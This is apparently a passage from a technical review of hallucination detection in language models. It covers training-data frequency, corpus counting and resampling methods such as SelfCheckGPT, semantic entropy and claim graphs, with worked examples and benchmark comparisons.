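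In the materials task, a singleton was a combination of elements that occurred only once. Water and hydrogen peroxide count as the same combination because both contain only hydrogen and oxygen, so a training set with a singleton rate of zero could still contain formulas seen only once. In the DNA task, a sequence was a singleton if no other example shared more than 150 of its 200 bases. Both definitions measure how isolated an example is, which is related to the theorem's singleton rate but not the same.

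Discoveries rose steadily with the singleton rate in both tasks and both models, whether the model had one attempt or sixteen. Hallucinations also rose with the singleton rate when the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on held-out materials from the 2024 snapshot. In a control that Miao and Kearns lacked, every training set had 10,000 examples from the same 5,000 combinations of elements, and only the share of singletons changed, from 0% to 40%. Discoveries still increased, but the control did not measure hallucinations, so it does not show whether singletons or variety alone caused the hallucinations in the biographies.

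As the theory predicted, the link weakened after three or five passes through the materials data instead of one. Calibration error grew with the singleton rate, and discoveries no longer increased. The experiments support the direction of the bounds, but Uzunoglu and colleagues did not compare the bounds with measured values, and α and β are hard to estimate.

For a checker, absence from the training data is therefore weaker evidence of fabrication for a chemical formula than for a birthday.

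### Counts in real training data

Invented biographies are much tidier than web text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, the best-known early work on real data, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a trivia question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and over 55% of those with 10,000. On a second set of questions, people did best on the ones with the fewest documents, so the rare questions were not simply harder.

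Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the original training data. It hardly changed on those with few, because the first model had already done badly on them. The experiment supports a causal link between the number of relevant documents and accuracy, but it provides little evidence about facts seen once.

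*When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) reports a smaller causal test on 50 pairs of fictional people. The researchers further trained copies of the same model on sentences that linked the two people in each pair to a keyword in varying proportions. The test prompt then included both biographies, only one of which met all the conditions in the question. The model's preference shifted towards the person who had appeared more often with the keyword in training.

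When a model's training data is public, researchers can study facts that appear in it only once. In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) picked out names that occur exactly once in the training corpus of OLMo 2, an open model family, and wrote multiple-choice questions from the passages containing them. The corpus has about 4 trillion tokens. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activations scored 84% on these rare facts, while the model's own answers scored only 54%. The gap narrowed in larger models. A model can evidently store information from a single mention but often fails to use it when answering.

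Frontier models show a similar pattern. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that the share of facts the models had stored was only about 5 percentage points lower for the least popular fifth of facts than for the most popular fifth. The gap was far larger for direct recall of the stored facts.

Reproducing an arbitrary string is harder than choosing an answer from a list. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) tried to extract email addresses from a model trained on a public corpus that includes messages from the energy company Enron. It recovered 3 of the 1,806 addresses that occurred once (about 1 in 600) and about 1 in 4 of those that occurred at least 50 times. The recovery rate barely changed up to 13 occurrences, then rose steeply. Details like these may be nearly as hard for a model to recall when it has seen them ten times as when it has seen them once.

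The same is probably true of references. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) uses citation counts as a proxy for how often a reference appears in GPT-4.1's undisclosed training data. The model reproduced computer science references almost word for word only when the paper had at least about 1,000 citations, although the required output format did not let it abstain. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) tested 38 models on more than 8,900 references. Model size and the topic's frequency in training data together explained 60% of the variation in recall across 16 of the models.

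*MemoReason* (2026) found no clear link between how common the names in a document were and how much worse an OLMo 3 model answered questions about it when the researchers replaced the real names with fictitious ones. Across 100 documents, the correlation was −0.10, with a confidence interval that included zero. If familiar names help, the loss should be larger for documents with common names. However, averaging frequency over all the names in a document is a crude measure, and the model could read the document when answering.

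### How counting goes wrong

A search for exact strings misses mentions that use other words and can return irrelevant pages. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, give the example of the Buffalo Bills, an American football team that a document may call "Buffalo", "The Bills" or just "the team". Adding "Buffalo" to the search brings in pages about the city. They labelled every mention of every entity in the English Wikipedia and trained small models on the result. Precision stayed above 97% for searches based on the labels but fell as low as 27% for string searches. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in Pythia-12B, another model with open data, accuracy followed how often an entity appeared under all its names more closely than how often the name in the question appeared.

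Two names can also occur together in a document that never states the fact. Kandpal and colleagues read 300 of the documents that their method had counted as relevant. They found that 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% had some relevant information, and 40% had none.

Missing a paraphrase makes a checker wrongly flag a supported claim, while counting an irrelevant co-occurrence makes it treat an invented claim as supported.

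### Searching the training data while the model answers

A checker could use such counts to judge individual answers. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) tested the simplest version of this idea in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*. They indexed the RedPajama models' 1.3 trillion training tokens and counted how often short token sequences from each question and answer occurred. On general knowledge questions, the counts for the question detected hallucinations with an AUROC of only about 0.6, lower than that of the model's own token probabilities.

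Adding the counts to those probabilities raised the accuracy of a small decision tree from 77.3% to 78.1% on one set of trivia questions and from 58.8% to 72.7% on a harder set. However, a simple cut-off on the probabilities alone reached 64.2% on the harder set, and part of the tree's improvement there came from catching cases in which the model had printed "Q:" instead of an answer.

Exact wording is a poor test of novelty. In the harder set, 44% of the five-token sequences in the questions occurred nowhere in the corpus, including some as ordinary as "asked king to send him".

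Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, count pairs of names instead. Their system uses the corpus to decide when a model should look something up in Wikipedia:

1. Before the model answers, the system counts how often each name in the question occurs in OLMo 2's training data. If the average is below 1,000, it searches Wikipedia first.
2. After each sentence, a small language model extracts claims in the form of two names and a relation, such as a film, "directed by" and a person.
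3. The system counts the passages of 1,000 tokens that contain both names. If any pair has a count of zero, it searches for the first name plus the relation, and the model rewrites the sentence.

For one test question, the system had to name the mother of the director of the film *Polish-Russian War*. The title was rare, so the system searched immediately, and the model correctly named Xawery Żuławski as the director. The model then said his mother was "Anna Żuławski". That name never appears with the director's in the corpus, so the system searched again and found the right answer, Małgorzata Braunek.

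On 1,000 questions that require several such steps, the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model gave the exact answer 20.1% of the time without any searches. The best competing method raised this to 25.3%, and QuCo-RAG raised it to 32.7%. A method that searched after every sentence made almost twice as many searches but reached only 21.1%, so more frequent searching does not explain the gain. Without the check on pairs of names, QuCo-RAG scored 27.6%.

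The default rule accepts a pair that occurs together even once, so it accepts true facts with a single source. Requiring 20 co-occurrences raised the score to 34.3% but took about a quarter more searches.

Min and colleagues separately examined how well the counts detect false claims, which better answers do not show. They sampled 200 wrong answers from each of two question sets, and a language model marked the hallucinated sentences.

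| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 183 | 202 |
| Flagged because two names never co-occur | 52% | 47% |
| Flagged after adding a search for the whole phrase | 81% | 77% |
| Share of the original misses due to a wrong relation | 68% | 59% |

In most of the misses, the two names occurred together but in a different relation. The phrase search in the third row catches many of these because it also flags a claim if the first name, the relation and the second name never occur in the corpus as one continuous string.

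Because the samples contained only wrong answers, the table gives no false alarm rate and can't be used to work out how many flags would be correct. The phrase search probably raises many false alarms, because true statements can take many forms and Zhang and colleagues found that even short sequences are often missing. The phrase search also increased the number of searches by 39% to 51%. An unnecessary search does little harm in a system like QuCo-RAG, but a checker who deleted every flagged sentence could lose a lot of true ones. A corpus also can't support claims about anything that happened after it was collected.

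Min and colleagues used OLMo 2's corpus as a substitute for the training data of models whose own data are not public. On the same multi-step questions, GPT-5-chat gave the exact answer 59.7% of the time with QuCo-RAG, compared with 51.0% for the best alternative. Kandpal and colleagues had already found that different corpora cover the same facts to a similar degree. When they ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents, the rankings from five corpora had correlations of 0.87 to 0.97. But most of those questions were about facts with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents. The substitute is much less reliable for a fact with a single source, because a page that one company's crawler collected may be missing from the open corpus.

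## How repeated sampling finds an unrepeated claim

Companies rarely publish their training data, but anyone who can use a model can ask it the same question again. Repeated sampling needs only the text of the answers. It measures how consistently the model makes a claim, whether or not the claim appeared in the training data.

### From an answer to a score

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Draw m resamples. Manakul and colleagues generated the answer under test at temperature 0 and then drew 20 resamples at temperature 1.
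2. Split the answer into claims.
3. Test whether each resample entails each claim.
4. For each claim, average the results over the m resamples.
5. Flag every claim whose average falls below a threshold.

The average is the claim's support share:

support share(c) = (1/m) × [e(r₁, c) + e(r₂, c) + … + e(rₘ, c)]

Here c is the claim, r₁ to rₘ are the resamples, and e is 1 if a resample entails the claim and 0 otherwise. The support share is therefore the support count divided by m. In the biography of the invented engineer Ilse Varnholt, four of the five resamples mention that she came from Odense, so that claim has a support share of 0.8. The false claim about her 1974 prize and the true one about her beekeeping both have a share of 0.

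A trained classifier usually gives a probability of entailment instead of a yes or no, and the checker can average these probabilities to get the support share. If the classifier gives 0.95 for each of the four resamples that mention Odense and 0.05 for the fifth, the support share is 0.77.

### SelfCheckGPT and the rarest word

For SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues scored whole sentences, so they skipped the second step, and their scores run the other way, with a high score marking a suspect sentence. They tried five ways of comparing a sentence with the resamples:

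- **BERTScore** measures how similar the sentence is to the closest sentence in each resample.
- **Question answering** turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions. A program answers them from the original text and then from each resample, and the score depends on how often the answers differ.
- **N-gram** counts how often the sentence's words, or short sequences of words, occur across all the texts.
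- **NLI** (natural language inference) uses a classifier to judge whether each resample contradicts the sentence.
- **Prompt** asks a language model whether each resample supports the sentence. "Yes" scores 0, "No" scores 1 and anything else scores 0.5.

The simplest n-gram version, unigram (max), comes closest to a direct test for singletons. It estimates each token's probability by counting how often the token appears across the answer and its 20 resamples, then dividing by the total number of tokens. A sentence's score is the negative log probability of its rarest token.

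The passages in the study averaged about 185 tokens, so 21 of them contain about 3,885 tokens. A token that occurs once in every passage has a probability of 21/3,885 and a score of 5.2. A token that occurs once in the answer and never in the resamples has a probability of 1/3,885 and a score of 8.3, the highest possible. One such token gives the sentence the top score, however common its other words are. A probability of zero would make the score infinite, but no token has one because the answer itself is included in the count.

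This method checks whether words recur, but a word can recur without the claim. If a resample mentions that Varnholt moved house in 1974, the year is no longer unique and the invented prize is harder to detect. A resample might also call her an apiarist, which supports the claim about the bees without repeating the word. Matching longer sequences would tie each word to its context, but Manakul and colleagues found that performance dropped as the sequences grew from one token to five. This is probably because resamples seldom express the same fact in the same words.

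*FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) counts facts instead of words. It writes each fact as a triple, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure), and scores it by the share of resamples that lack that triple. Exact matching would fail if one text produced "member of" and another "sings in", so the language model that extracts triples from the resamples receives a list of the names and relations already found in the answer. In another version, a language model judges whether each resample supports the triple, so the wording does not have to match.

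### Matching claims and asking new questions

A classifier trained on shorter texts can have difficulty comparing a short claim with a whole biography. One alternative is to split the resamples too and compare each claim with its closest counterpart in each resample. For the claim that Varnholt won a prize in 1974, the closest counterpart might be that she won it in 1971. An entailment test would correctly find no support. But Bouchard and colleagues also describe versions that measure general similarity, and these could count the 1971 sentence as support because it differs from the claim only in the year.

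Neither method helps when the resamples don't mention the topic. Farquhar and colleagues address this by turning each claim into a question and asking the model that question several times. For the claim about the bees, the checker might ask what Varnholt did in retirement. If every answer is "kept bees", the claim is no longer suspect, even though no other biography mentioned it.

The checker then groups answers with the same meaning, which in practice means answers that entail each other, and calculates the semantic entropy:

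semantic entropy = −Σ p ln p

The sum runs over the different meanings, and p is the share of answers with each meaning. If all the answers have the same meaning, the entropy is 0. If five answers have five different meanings, it is ln 5, or about 1.61. Suppose the question is which year she won the prize, and the five answers are 1974, 1974, 1971, 1971 and 1968. The shares are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the entropy is about 1.05.

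The choice of question affects what the answers can test. Asking for the year assumes she won the prize, so the answers can cast doubt on the date but don't directly test whether she won a prize. A question can also have several correct answers. Bouchard and colleagues discuss the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor. She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so different answers to "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" could all be true. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but gives away the answer. A longer unit can help, because a sentence listing all five professions has a natural question with one complete answer.

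### The claim-answer graph

Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, in *Graph-based Uncertainty Metrics for Long-form Language Model Outputs*, split several answers into claims and merge the claims into one list without duplicates. They then build a graph with a node for every answer and every claim, and link an answer to a claim if the answer entails it. A node's degree is its number of links. For a claim in the answer under test, the degree is its support count plus one, because that answer is also linked to it.

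With five resamples, a claim's support count can take only six values, so ties are common. Jiang and colleagues break some of them with closeness, which measures how near a node is to the rest of the graph. In a connected graph, a node's closeness is the number of other nodes divided by the sum of its shortest distances to them.

For example, the graph for Varnholt has six answers and eight claims. Five claims come from the original biography, and three resamples each add another year for the prize: 1971, 1968 and 1979. Suppose the resample with 1979 is also the one that leaves out Odense. The 1974 claim is one step from the biography, two from each of the biography's four other claims, three from each of the five resamples, and four from each of the three other prize claims. These distances total 36, so the 1974 claim's closeness is 13/36, or 0.36.

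| Claim | Degree | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Was a civil engineer | 6 | 0.65 |
| Studied in Copenhagen (false) | 6 | 0.65 |
| Came from Odense | 5 | 0.54 |
| Won a prize in 1974 (false) | 1 | 0.36 |
| Kept bees in retirement | 1 | 0.36 |
| Won a prize in 1971 (false) | 1 | 0.34 |
| Won a prize in 1979 (false) | 1 | 0.33 |

The 1979 claim ranks below the 1971 one because the answer containing it has less in common with the other answers. Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in real data, where false claims tended to be farther from other claims than true ones were.

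But the claims about the 1974 prize and the bees still tie. Both are linked only to the original biography, so they have identical positions in the graph, and no measure based on the graph's shape can separate them. Closeness can therefore rank singletons from different answers, or claims with equal but higher counts, but it can't rank singletons from the same answer.

That requires information from outside the graph. Jiang and colleagues also tried asking the model how likely each claim was, with options from "No chance (0%)" to "Almost certain (100%)", and combining its answer with the support share. This can break the tie if the model rates the claim about the bees as more likely than the one about the prize.

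### Silence and contradiction

Three of the five resamples contradict the claim about the prize and two don't address it, while none of the five mentions the bees. A classifier can capture this difference because it divides its probability among entailment, contradiction and neutral, where neutral means that the resample neither entails nor contradicts the claim.

Bouchard and colleagues compare three scores based on these probabilities. Entailment uses only the probability of entailment, so a response counts against the claim if it contradicts the claim or doesn't mention it. Non-contradiction is one minus the probability of contradiction, so a response that doesn't mention the claim counts in the claim's favour. Contrasted entailment ignores the neutral probability and divides the probability of entailment by the sum of the probabilities of entailment and contradiction.

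Suppose the classifier gives a contradicting resample 0.02 for entailment, 0.08 for neutral and 0.90 for contradiction, and a silent one 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02. Averaged over five resamples, the scores are:

| Claim | Entailment | Non-contradiction | Contrasted entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won a prize in 1974 (false) | 0.02 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Kept bees in retirement (true) | 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

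Both alternatives separate the two claims, whereas entailment barely does. But non-contradiction would also give a high score to an invented detail that no resample mentions. Contrasted entailment is unstable when a resample doesn't mention the claim, because it then compares two very small probabilities. If the classifier gave such resamples 0.01 for entailment and 0.04 for contradiction, the score for the bees would fall from 0.60 to 0.20, even though the resamples would still not mention them.

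SelfCheckGPT includes both approaches. Its NLI variant ignores the neutral probability, while its prompt variant has a model judge whether the resample supports the sentence, so a resample that omits the claim should produce a "No" and count against the sentence. When Bouchard and colleagues compared whole resamples with individual claims, plain entailment beat both alternatives for every model and data set. Omission therefore seems to be useful evidence on average, though it is misleading about the bees.

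### How often chance hides a claim

If each resample has a probability p of containing a claim, all m resamples miss it with probability

(1 − p)^m

| Probability of the claim in one resample | Missed by 5 | Missed by 10 | Missed by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| 0.2 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | Under 0.00001 |

The formula assumes independent resamples and a perfect entailment test. To bring the chance of missing a claim below 5%, a checker needs 5 resamples if p is 0.5, 14 if it is 0.2, and 59 if it is 0.05. The probability that a resample includes a true but minor detail can easily be 0.05.

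Bayes' rule gives the probability that a flagged claim is false. Suppose that 30% of claims are false, and that 60% of the false claims and 15% of the true ones appear in none of the resamples. Of 1,000 claims, 300 are false and 700 are true. A checker that flags every unrepeated claim flags 180 false claims and 105 true ones, so about 63% of its 285 flags are correct. It misses the other 120 false claims, which make up about 17% of the 715 unflagged claims.

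Roughly these rates would arise with five resamples if every false claim had a probability of 0.1 of appearing in a resample and every true claim had a probability of 0.32. The same probabilities show what happens if the checker draws ten:

| Rule | False claims flagged (of 300) | True claims flagged (of 700) | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support in 5 resamples | 177 | 102 | 64% |
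| No support in 10 resamples | 105 | 15 | 88% |
| Support in at most 1 of 10 resamples | 221 | 84 | 72% |

If a checker flags a claim only when no resample supports it, doubling the number of resamples makes each flag more reliable but catches fewer false claims, because some false claims recur by chance. Flagging claims with at most one supporting resample out of ten is more reliable, and catches more false claims, than flagging only those with none out of five. A checker who draws more resamples should therefore also raise the cut-off.

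Real claims vary much more than this. More resamples make little difference for a false claim that the model almost always or almost never repeats. In their tests, Bouchard and colleagues found negligible gains beyond five resamples.

### Choosing a threshold

A checker can also set the threshold from examples. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, start with a calibration set of prompts that the model answers correctly. They then calculate how unusual a new prompt's score would be among them:

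(1 + number of calibration prompts that look at least as suspect) ÷ (1 + size of the calibration set)

If 3 of 99 calibration prompts look at least as suspect as the new one, the result is (3 + 1)/(99 + 1), or 0.04. The user sets an acceptable false alarm rate, and the method flags the prompt if the result is below that rate reduced by a safety margin. With a large enough calibration set, the actual false alarm rate very probably stays within the rate the user accepts. When combining several scores, the method lowers the cut-offs to allow for the extra chances of a false alarm.

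The guarantee depends on how Li and colleagues decide which prompts the model answers correctly. They require at least 18 of 20 sampled answers to share enough wording with a reference answer, but shared wording is a crude measure of truth.

Their test also judges a whole prompt, and applying it to individual claims would cause problems when many claims tie on support count. Suppose again that 15% of true claims have no support in five resamples. Even a claim with no support would then get a result of about 0.15, because 15% of the true claims in the calibration set would have no support either. A checker who wanted a false alarm rate of at most 10% could not flag any claim. More resamples or a way to break the ties would solve this.

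### Estimating the answers not yet sampled

The Good-Turing estimate also applies to a model's own answers, where it predicts how likely the next answer is to have a new meaning. It equals f₁/n, where n is the number of answers and f₁ is the number of meanings that occurred only once.

Suppose the model gives 1974, 1971, 1968 and 1979 as the year of Varnholt's prize with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The five answers from earlier were 1974, 1974, 1971, 1971 and 1968. Only 1968 occurred once, so the estimated missing mass is 1/5, or 0.2. The actual missing mass is 0.1, the probability of the unseen year 1979.

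A meaning with probability p is absent from all n answers with probability (1 − p)^n, its miss probability. When it is absent, it adds p to the missing mass. The average missing mass is therefore the sum of p(1 − p)^n over all meanings, as *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) sets out. For the four years and five answers, the average is 0.21.

With so few answers, the estimate for any one question is rough. McCabe and Huang cite a result showing that, in the worst case, its mean squared error is at least about 0.608/n for n answers. For ten answers, this corresponds to a typical error of about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

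Unseen meanings also make semantic entropy too low. The five answers gave an entropy of 1.05, but the model's actual probabilities give 1.28. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, show that this happens with real models at the usual sample sizes, using 100 answers per question as the reference. They build on an older correction from ecology, where researchers estimate the diversity of species from small samples. It works as follows:

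1. Multiply each observed share by the estimated coverage, which is 1 − f₁/n. In the example, coverage is 0.8, so the shares of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 become 0.32, 0.32 and 0.16.
2. Calculate −p ln p for each adjusted share.
3. Divide each result by 1 − (1 − p)^n, the chance of seeing that meaning at all, so that rare meanings count for more.
4. Add the results.

The corrected entropy is 1.36, which is slightly too high but much closer to 1.28. The correction fails when every answer has a different meaning, because the estimated coverage is then zero. In that case, McCabe and colleagues estimate the number of meanings from how similar the answers are. Their version had a smaller error than both the uncorrected entropy and the older correction in all 20 combinations of model and data set.

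Pan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Unseen Mass*, also use meanings that occur twice. Part of their method estimates the missing mass as

(1/n)(1 − 2.08/n^0.7) f₁ + (4.1/n^1.7) f₂

where f₂ is the number of meanings seen twice. For the five answers about the prize, the formula gives 0.60, far above the actual 0.1, because each of the two years seen twice adds 0.27. This is only one small example. On average over real questions, the full method, which also uses the similarity between answers, estimated the number of meanings better than the alternatives did. It helped detect wrong answers most with five samples, while simpler scores did as well or better with eight or ten.

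McCabe and Huang instead estimate the missing mass by repeated adjustment. They guess a value, use it to adjust the observed shares, calculate how much mass a sample of the same size should miss on average, and repeat until the guess matches the calculated value. This estimates entropy well in simulations, but it improves the detection of wrong answers only modestly. Detection only requires ranking the answers from most to least suspect, and a correction that raises every entropy by a similar amount barely changes the ranking.

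None of these corrections distinguishes varied wrong answers from varied right ones. If someone asks for an example of a Danish bridge, each answer might name a different real bridge, and the missing mass and the entropy would both be high even though every answer was correct.

### Calls and comparisons

The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need. The table uses typical figures from Bouchard and colleagues: 25 claims in an answer, ten resamples, and about 75 different claims in the pooled list. In the question method, the checker writes one question per claim and asks it six times.

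| Method | Comparisons | Extra language model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claim against whole answer | 250 | 11 |
| Matched claims | 6,250 | 21 |
| Questions made from claims | 125 | 176 |
| Claim-answer graph | 750 | 31 |

The calls include drawing the resamples, splitting texts into claims, merging the lists, and writing and answering the questions. Bouchard and colleagues left out matched claims because of the number of comparisons. The calls vary in length, since a resample is a whole biography while the answer to a question may be a single year.

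The table covers the case where a small classifier makes the comparisons, which takes little compute. If a language model makes them, each comparison can require another call. Jiang and colleagues used a language model for the comparisons in their graph, which at these sizes would mean up to 750 additional calls. SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant requires about 160 additional calls for a typical passage of eight sentences with 20 resamples. The unigram variant requires no calls after the resampling.

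The usual semantic entropy procedure takes ten answers, even for a short question. Ten answers form 45 pairs, so testing entailment in both directions can take 90 comparisons. In *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025) reduce the number of answers by drawing one at a time and stopping when the entropy estimate is precise enough. Their method starts with assumptions about how many different meanings the answers to a question are likely to have, and updates them after each answer.

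The method also uses the probability that the model assigned to each answer. If the first answer has a probability of 0.95, all other meanings together can have at most 0.05, so the entropy is low and more answers would add little. If the first answer has a probability of 0.05, much more remains unknown and the method keeps sampling. On average, Ciosek and colleagues needed 59% as many answers as the standard procedure to detect hallucinations equally well. But the method requires access to the model's probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

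## How accurately sampling picks out false claims

Researchers test sampling methods on answers whose errors are already known, and measure how well a method ranks false parts as more suspect than true ones. Results vary widely with the text, the model and how the researchers label errors.

### SelfCheckGPT on GPT-3 passages

In the best-known early test, Manakul and colleagues (2023) ran SelfCheckGPT on 238 GPT-3 passages they had annotated. Guessing on these passages gives an AUPRC of 0.730. The prompt variant, which has a language model compare each sentence with the resamples, did best at 0.934. The rarest-word variant reached 0.856.

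These scores depend partly on passages that GPT-3 invented entirely. Annotators found major inaccuracies in 761 of the false sentences and minor ones in the other 631, and in 32 passages every sentence had a major inaccuracy. For a harder test, Manakul and colleagues removed those 32 passages and counted only major inaccuracies as errors in the rest. Flagging a sentence with a minor inaccuracy, such as one wrong date in a mostly correct sentence, therefore lowered the score.

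| Method | AUPRC, all false sentences | AUPRC, harder test |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.730 | 0.297 |
| Language model compares sentence with resamples | 0.934 | 0.532 |
| Classifier compares sentence with resamples | 0.925 | 0.452 |
| Rarest word | 0.856 | 0.410 |
| GPT-3's probability for its least likely token | 0.875 | 0.359 |

The best variant closes 76% of the gap between guessing and a perfect score on the full set, but only 33% on the harder test. The rarest-word variant closes 47% and 16%. On the full set, it also does slightly worse than GPT-3's own token probabilities, which require no resampling.

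Manakul and colleagues also replaced the resamples with the first paragraph of the person's real Wikipedia article. This barely changed the best variant's score on the full set (0.936), but raised it from 0.532 to 0.653 on the harder test. Resamples are therefore a much poorer guide than a reliable document where true and invented material are mixed. Drawing more resamples would probably not close this gap, since using 4 instead of 20 lowered the correlation between the method's passage scores and the human ones only from 0.78 to 0.76.

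### Single facts instead of sentences

Sawczyn and colleagues extracted 5,488 facts from the same GPT-3 passages and had GPT-4o label each one by comparing it with the person's Wikipedia biography. Guessing would give an AUPRC of 0.658. Asking Llama 3.1 70B whether each resample supported the fact gave 0.934, and counting the resamples that contained exactly the same triple gave 0.880. Assigning each fact the average SelfCheckGPT score of the sentences that contained it gave 0.862.

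They also built a second test set, FavaMultiSamples, from answers to knowledge-heavy questions in many fields. It has human labels only at the sentence level, and about 22% of the sentences are false. SelfCheckGPT's best variant scored 0.469 on this set. The lower share of false sentences explains part of the drop from 0.93, but the method also got only 32% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, about the same as on the harder GPT-3 test.

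The choice of comparison method mattered more on this set too. SelfCheckGPT scored 0.326 when a small classifier compared the sentences with the resamples, and 0.469 when a language model did. Exact counting of triples was the weakest of the three fact-based methods on the GPT-3 passages, but here it scored highest of all, at 0.485. Sawczyn and colleagues suggest that the best method depends on features of the text such as sentence length, fact density and use of lists.

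### Plain counting and closeness

In 2024, Jiang and colleagues tested claims that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B made about 100 people from FActScore, a collection of people with Wikipedia articles, and 100 varied subjects from the question set PopQA. They had more than 2,000 claims on average for each combination of model and collection. They compared counting the answers that entail a claim with measuring the claim's closeness in the claim-answer graph.

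| Model and subjects | Counting, 5 answers | Counting, 10 answers | Closeness, 5 answers | Closeness, 10 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, biographies | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4, biographies | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3, biographies | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| GPT-3.5, PopQA | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4, PopQA | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3, PopQA | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

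Counting had a higher AUROC than every method that relied only on asking the model about its confidence. Closeness scored higher than counting in all twelve comparisons, and the differences were statistically significant.

Part of the improvement from closeness seems to come from breaking ties. Adding the model's stated confidence to the count also breaks ties. For GPT-3.5 biographies with five answers, this raised the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.87, more than half of the improvement from closeness. But for GPT-4 biographies with ten answers, it made no difference.

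### Smaller gains in a later comparison

Bouchard and colleagues found lower scores and almost no benefit from the graph. They tested five later models on two data sets, with ten resamples per question. One data set had 500 requests for biographies, taken from FActScore. The other, FactScore-STEM-Geo, had 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains.

The table gives the AUROC of the best version of each method. "Entailment" compares each claim with whole resamples, and "questions" turns claims into questions.

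| Model | Biographies: entailment | Biographies: graph | Biographies: questions | Science and geography: entailment | Science and geography: graph | Science and geography: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.794 | 0.800 | 0.654 | 0.671 | 0.673 | 0.590 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.755 | 0.759 | 0.644 | 0.669 | 0.670 | 0.557 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.774 | 0.783 | 0.623 | 0.718 | 0.716 | 0.582 |
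| GPT-4o | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.618 | 0.703 | 0.704 | 0.555 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.791 | 0.794 | 0.634 | 0.672 | 0.664 | 0.578 |

The best score for each model and data set ranges from 0.67 to 0.80. The graph takes more computation than simple entailment but never improves the score by as much as 0.01. Asking questions about claims is much less accurate, and usually less accurate than asking the model to state its confidence in the claim. Bouchard and colleagues attribute this partly to questions with several correct answers.

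Judging whole sentences was harder than judging claims. The best sentence-level AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.72, and for every model and data set it was below the best claim-level score.

Going from one resample to three raised the AUROC of entailment by about 0.05 to 0.07, but going beyond five typically added less than 0.01. A shortage of resamples therefore does not explain why science and geography scores stayed near 0.7.

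### Why the two studies may differ

The studies differ in too many ways to identify a single cause of the lower scores, but it can't be the number of resamples. Bouchard and colleagues drew ten, while Jiang and colleagues' five-answer test compared each claim with only the other four answers.

Tied scores probably explain much of the disagreement about closeness. Jiang and colleagues had a language model give a yes or no for each claim and answer, so with five answers a claim could get only one of five scores. Bouchard and colleagues averaged probabilities from a classifier, which rarely produces exact ties, so closeness had fewer ties to break. Ties would also explain why doubling the number of answers raised the AUROC of Jiang and colleagues' counts by 0.02 to 0.03 but hardly affected the averaged probabilities.

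Jiang and colleagues pooled claims from five answers, four of them generated at temperature 1, whereas Bouchard and colleagues judged only the claims in the answer under test. Such a pool contains one-off inventions from every answer, and closeness can rank inventions from different answers against each other.

The quality of the entailment judgements may also matter. Jiang and colleagues used the same large model that wrote the answers, while Bouchard and colleagues used a much smaller classifier. On FavaMultiSamples, replacing a classifier with a language model made a large difference to SelfCheckGPT, so the same change might raise Bouchard and colleagues' scores. They list the choice of classifier among the settings they did not vary.

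Finally, the models differ. A newer model might make fewer random errors, so a larger share of its errors would be repeated ones, which resampling can't detect. The results are inconclusive. GPT-4o, the most accurate of the five models on both data sets, had the lowest AUROC for biographies but the second highest for science and geography.

### Sampling against other detectors

Resampling competes with methods that need only one answer. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 data sets under the same conditions. The study used two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and five resamples for the methods that needed them. The detectors evaluated whole answers, so the results show how useful resampling is in general but not how well it finds one false claim in a long text.

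The table shows a selection of the detectors, with AUROCs averaged over eight question-answering data sets.

| Detector | Evidence used | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT with a classifier | Resamples | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | Resamples and their probabilities | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities of one answer | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
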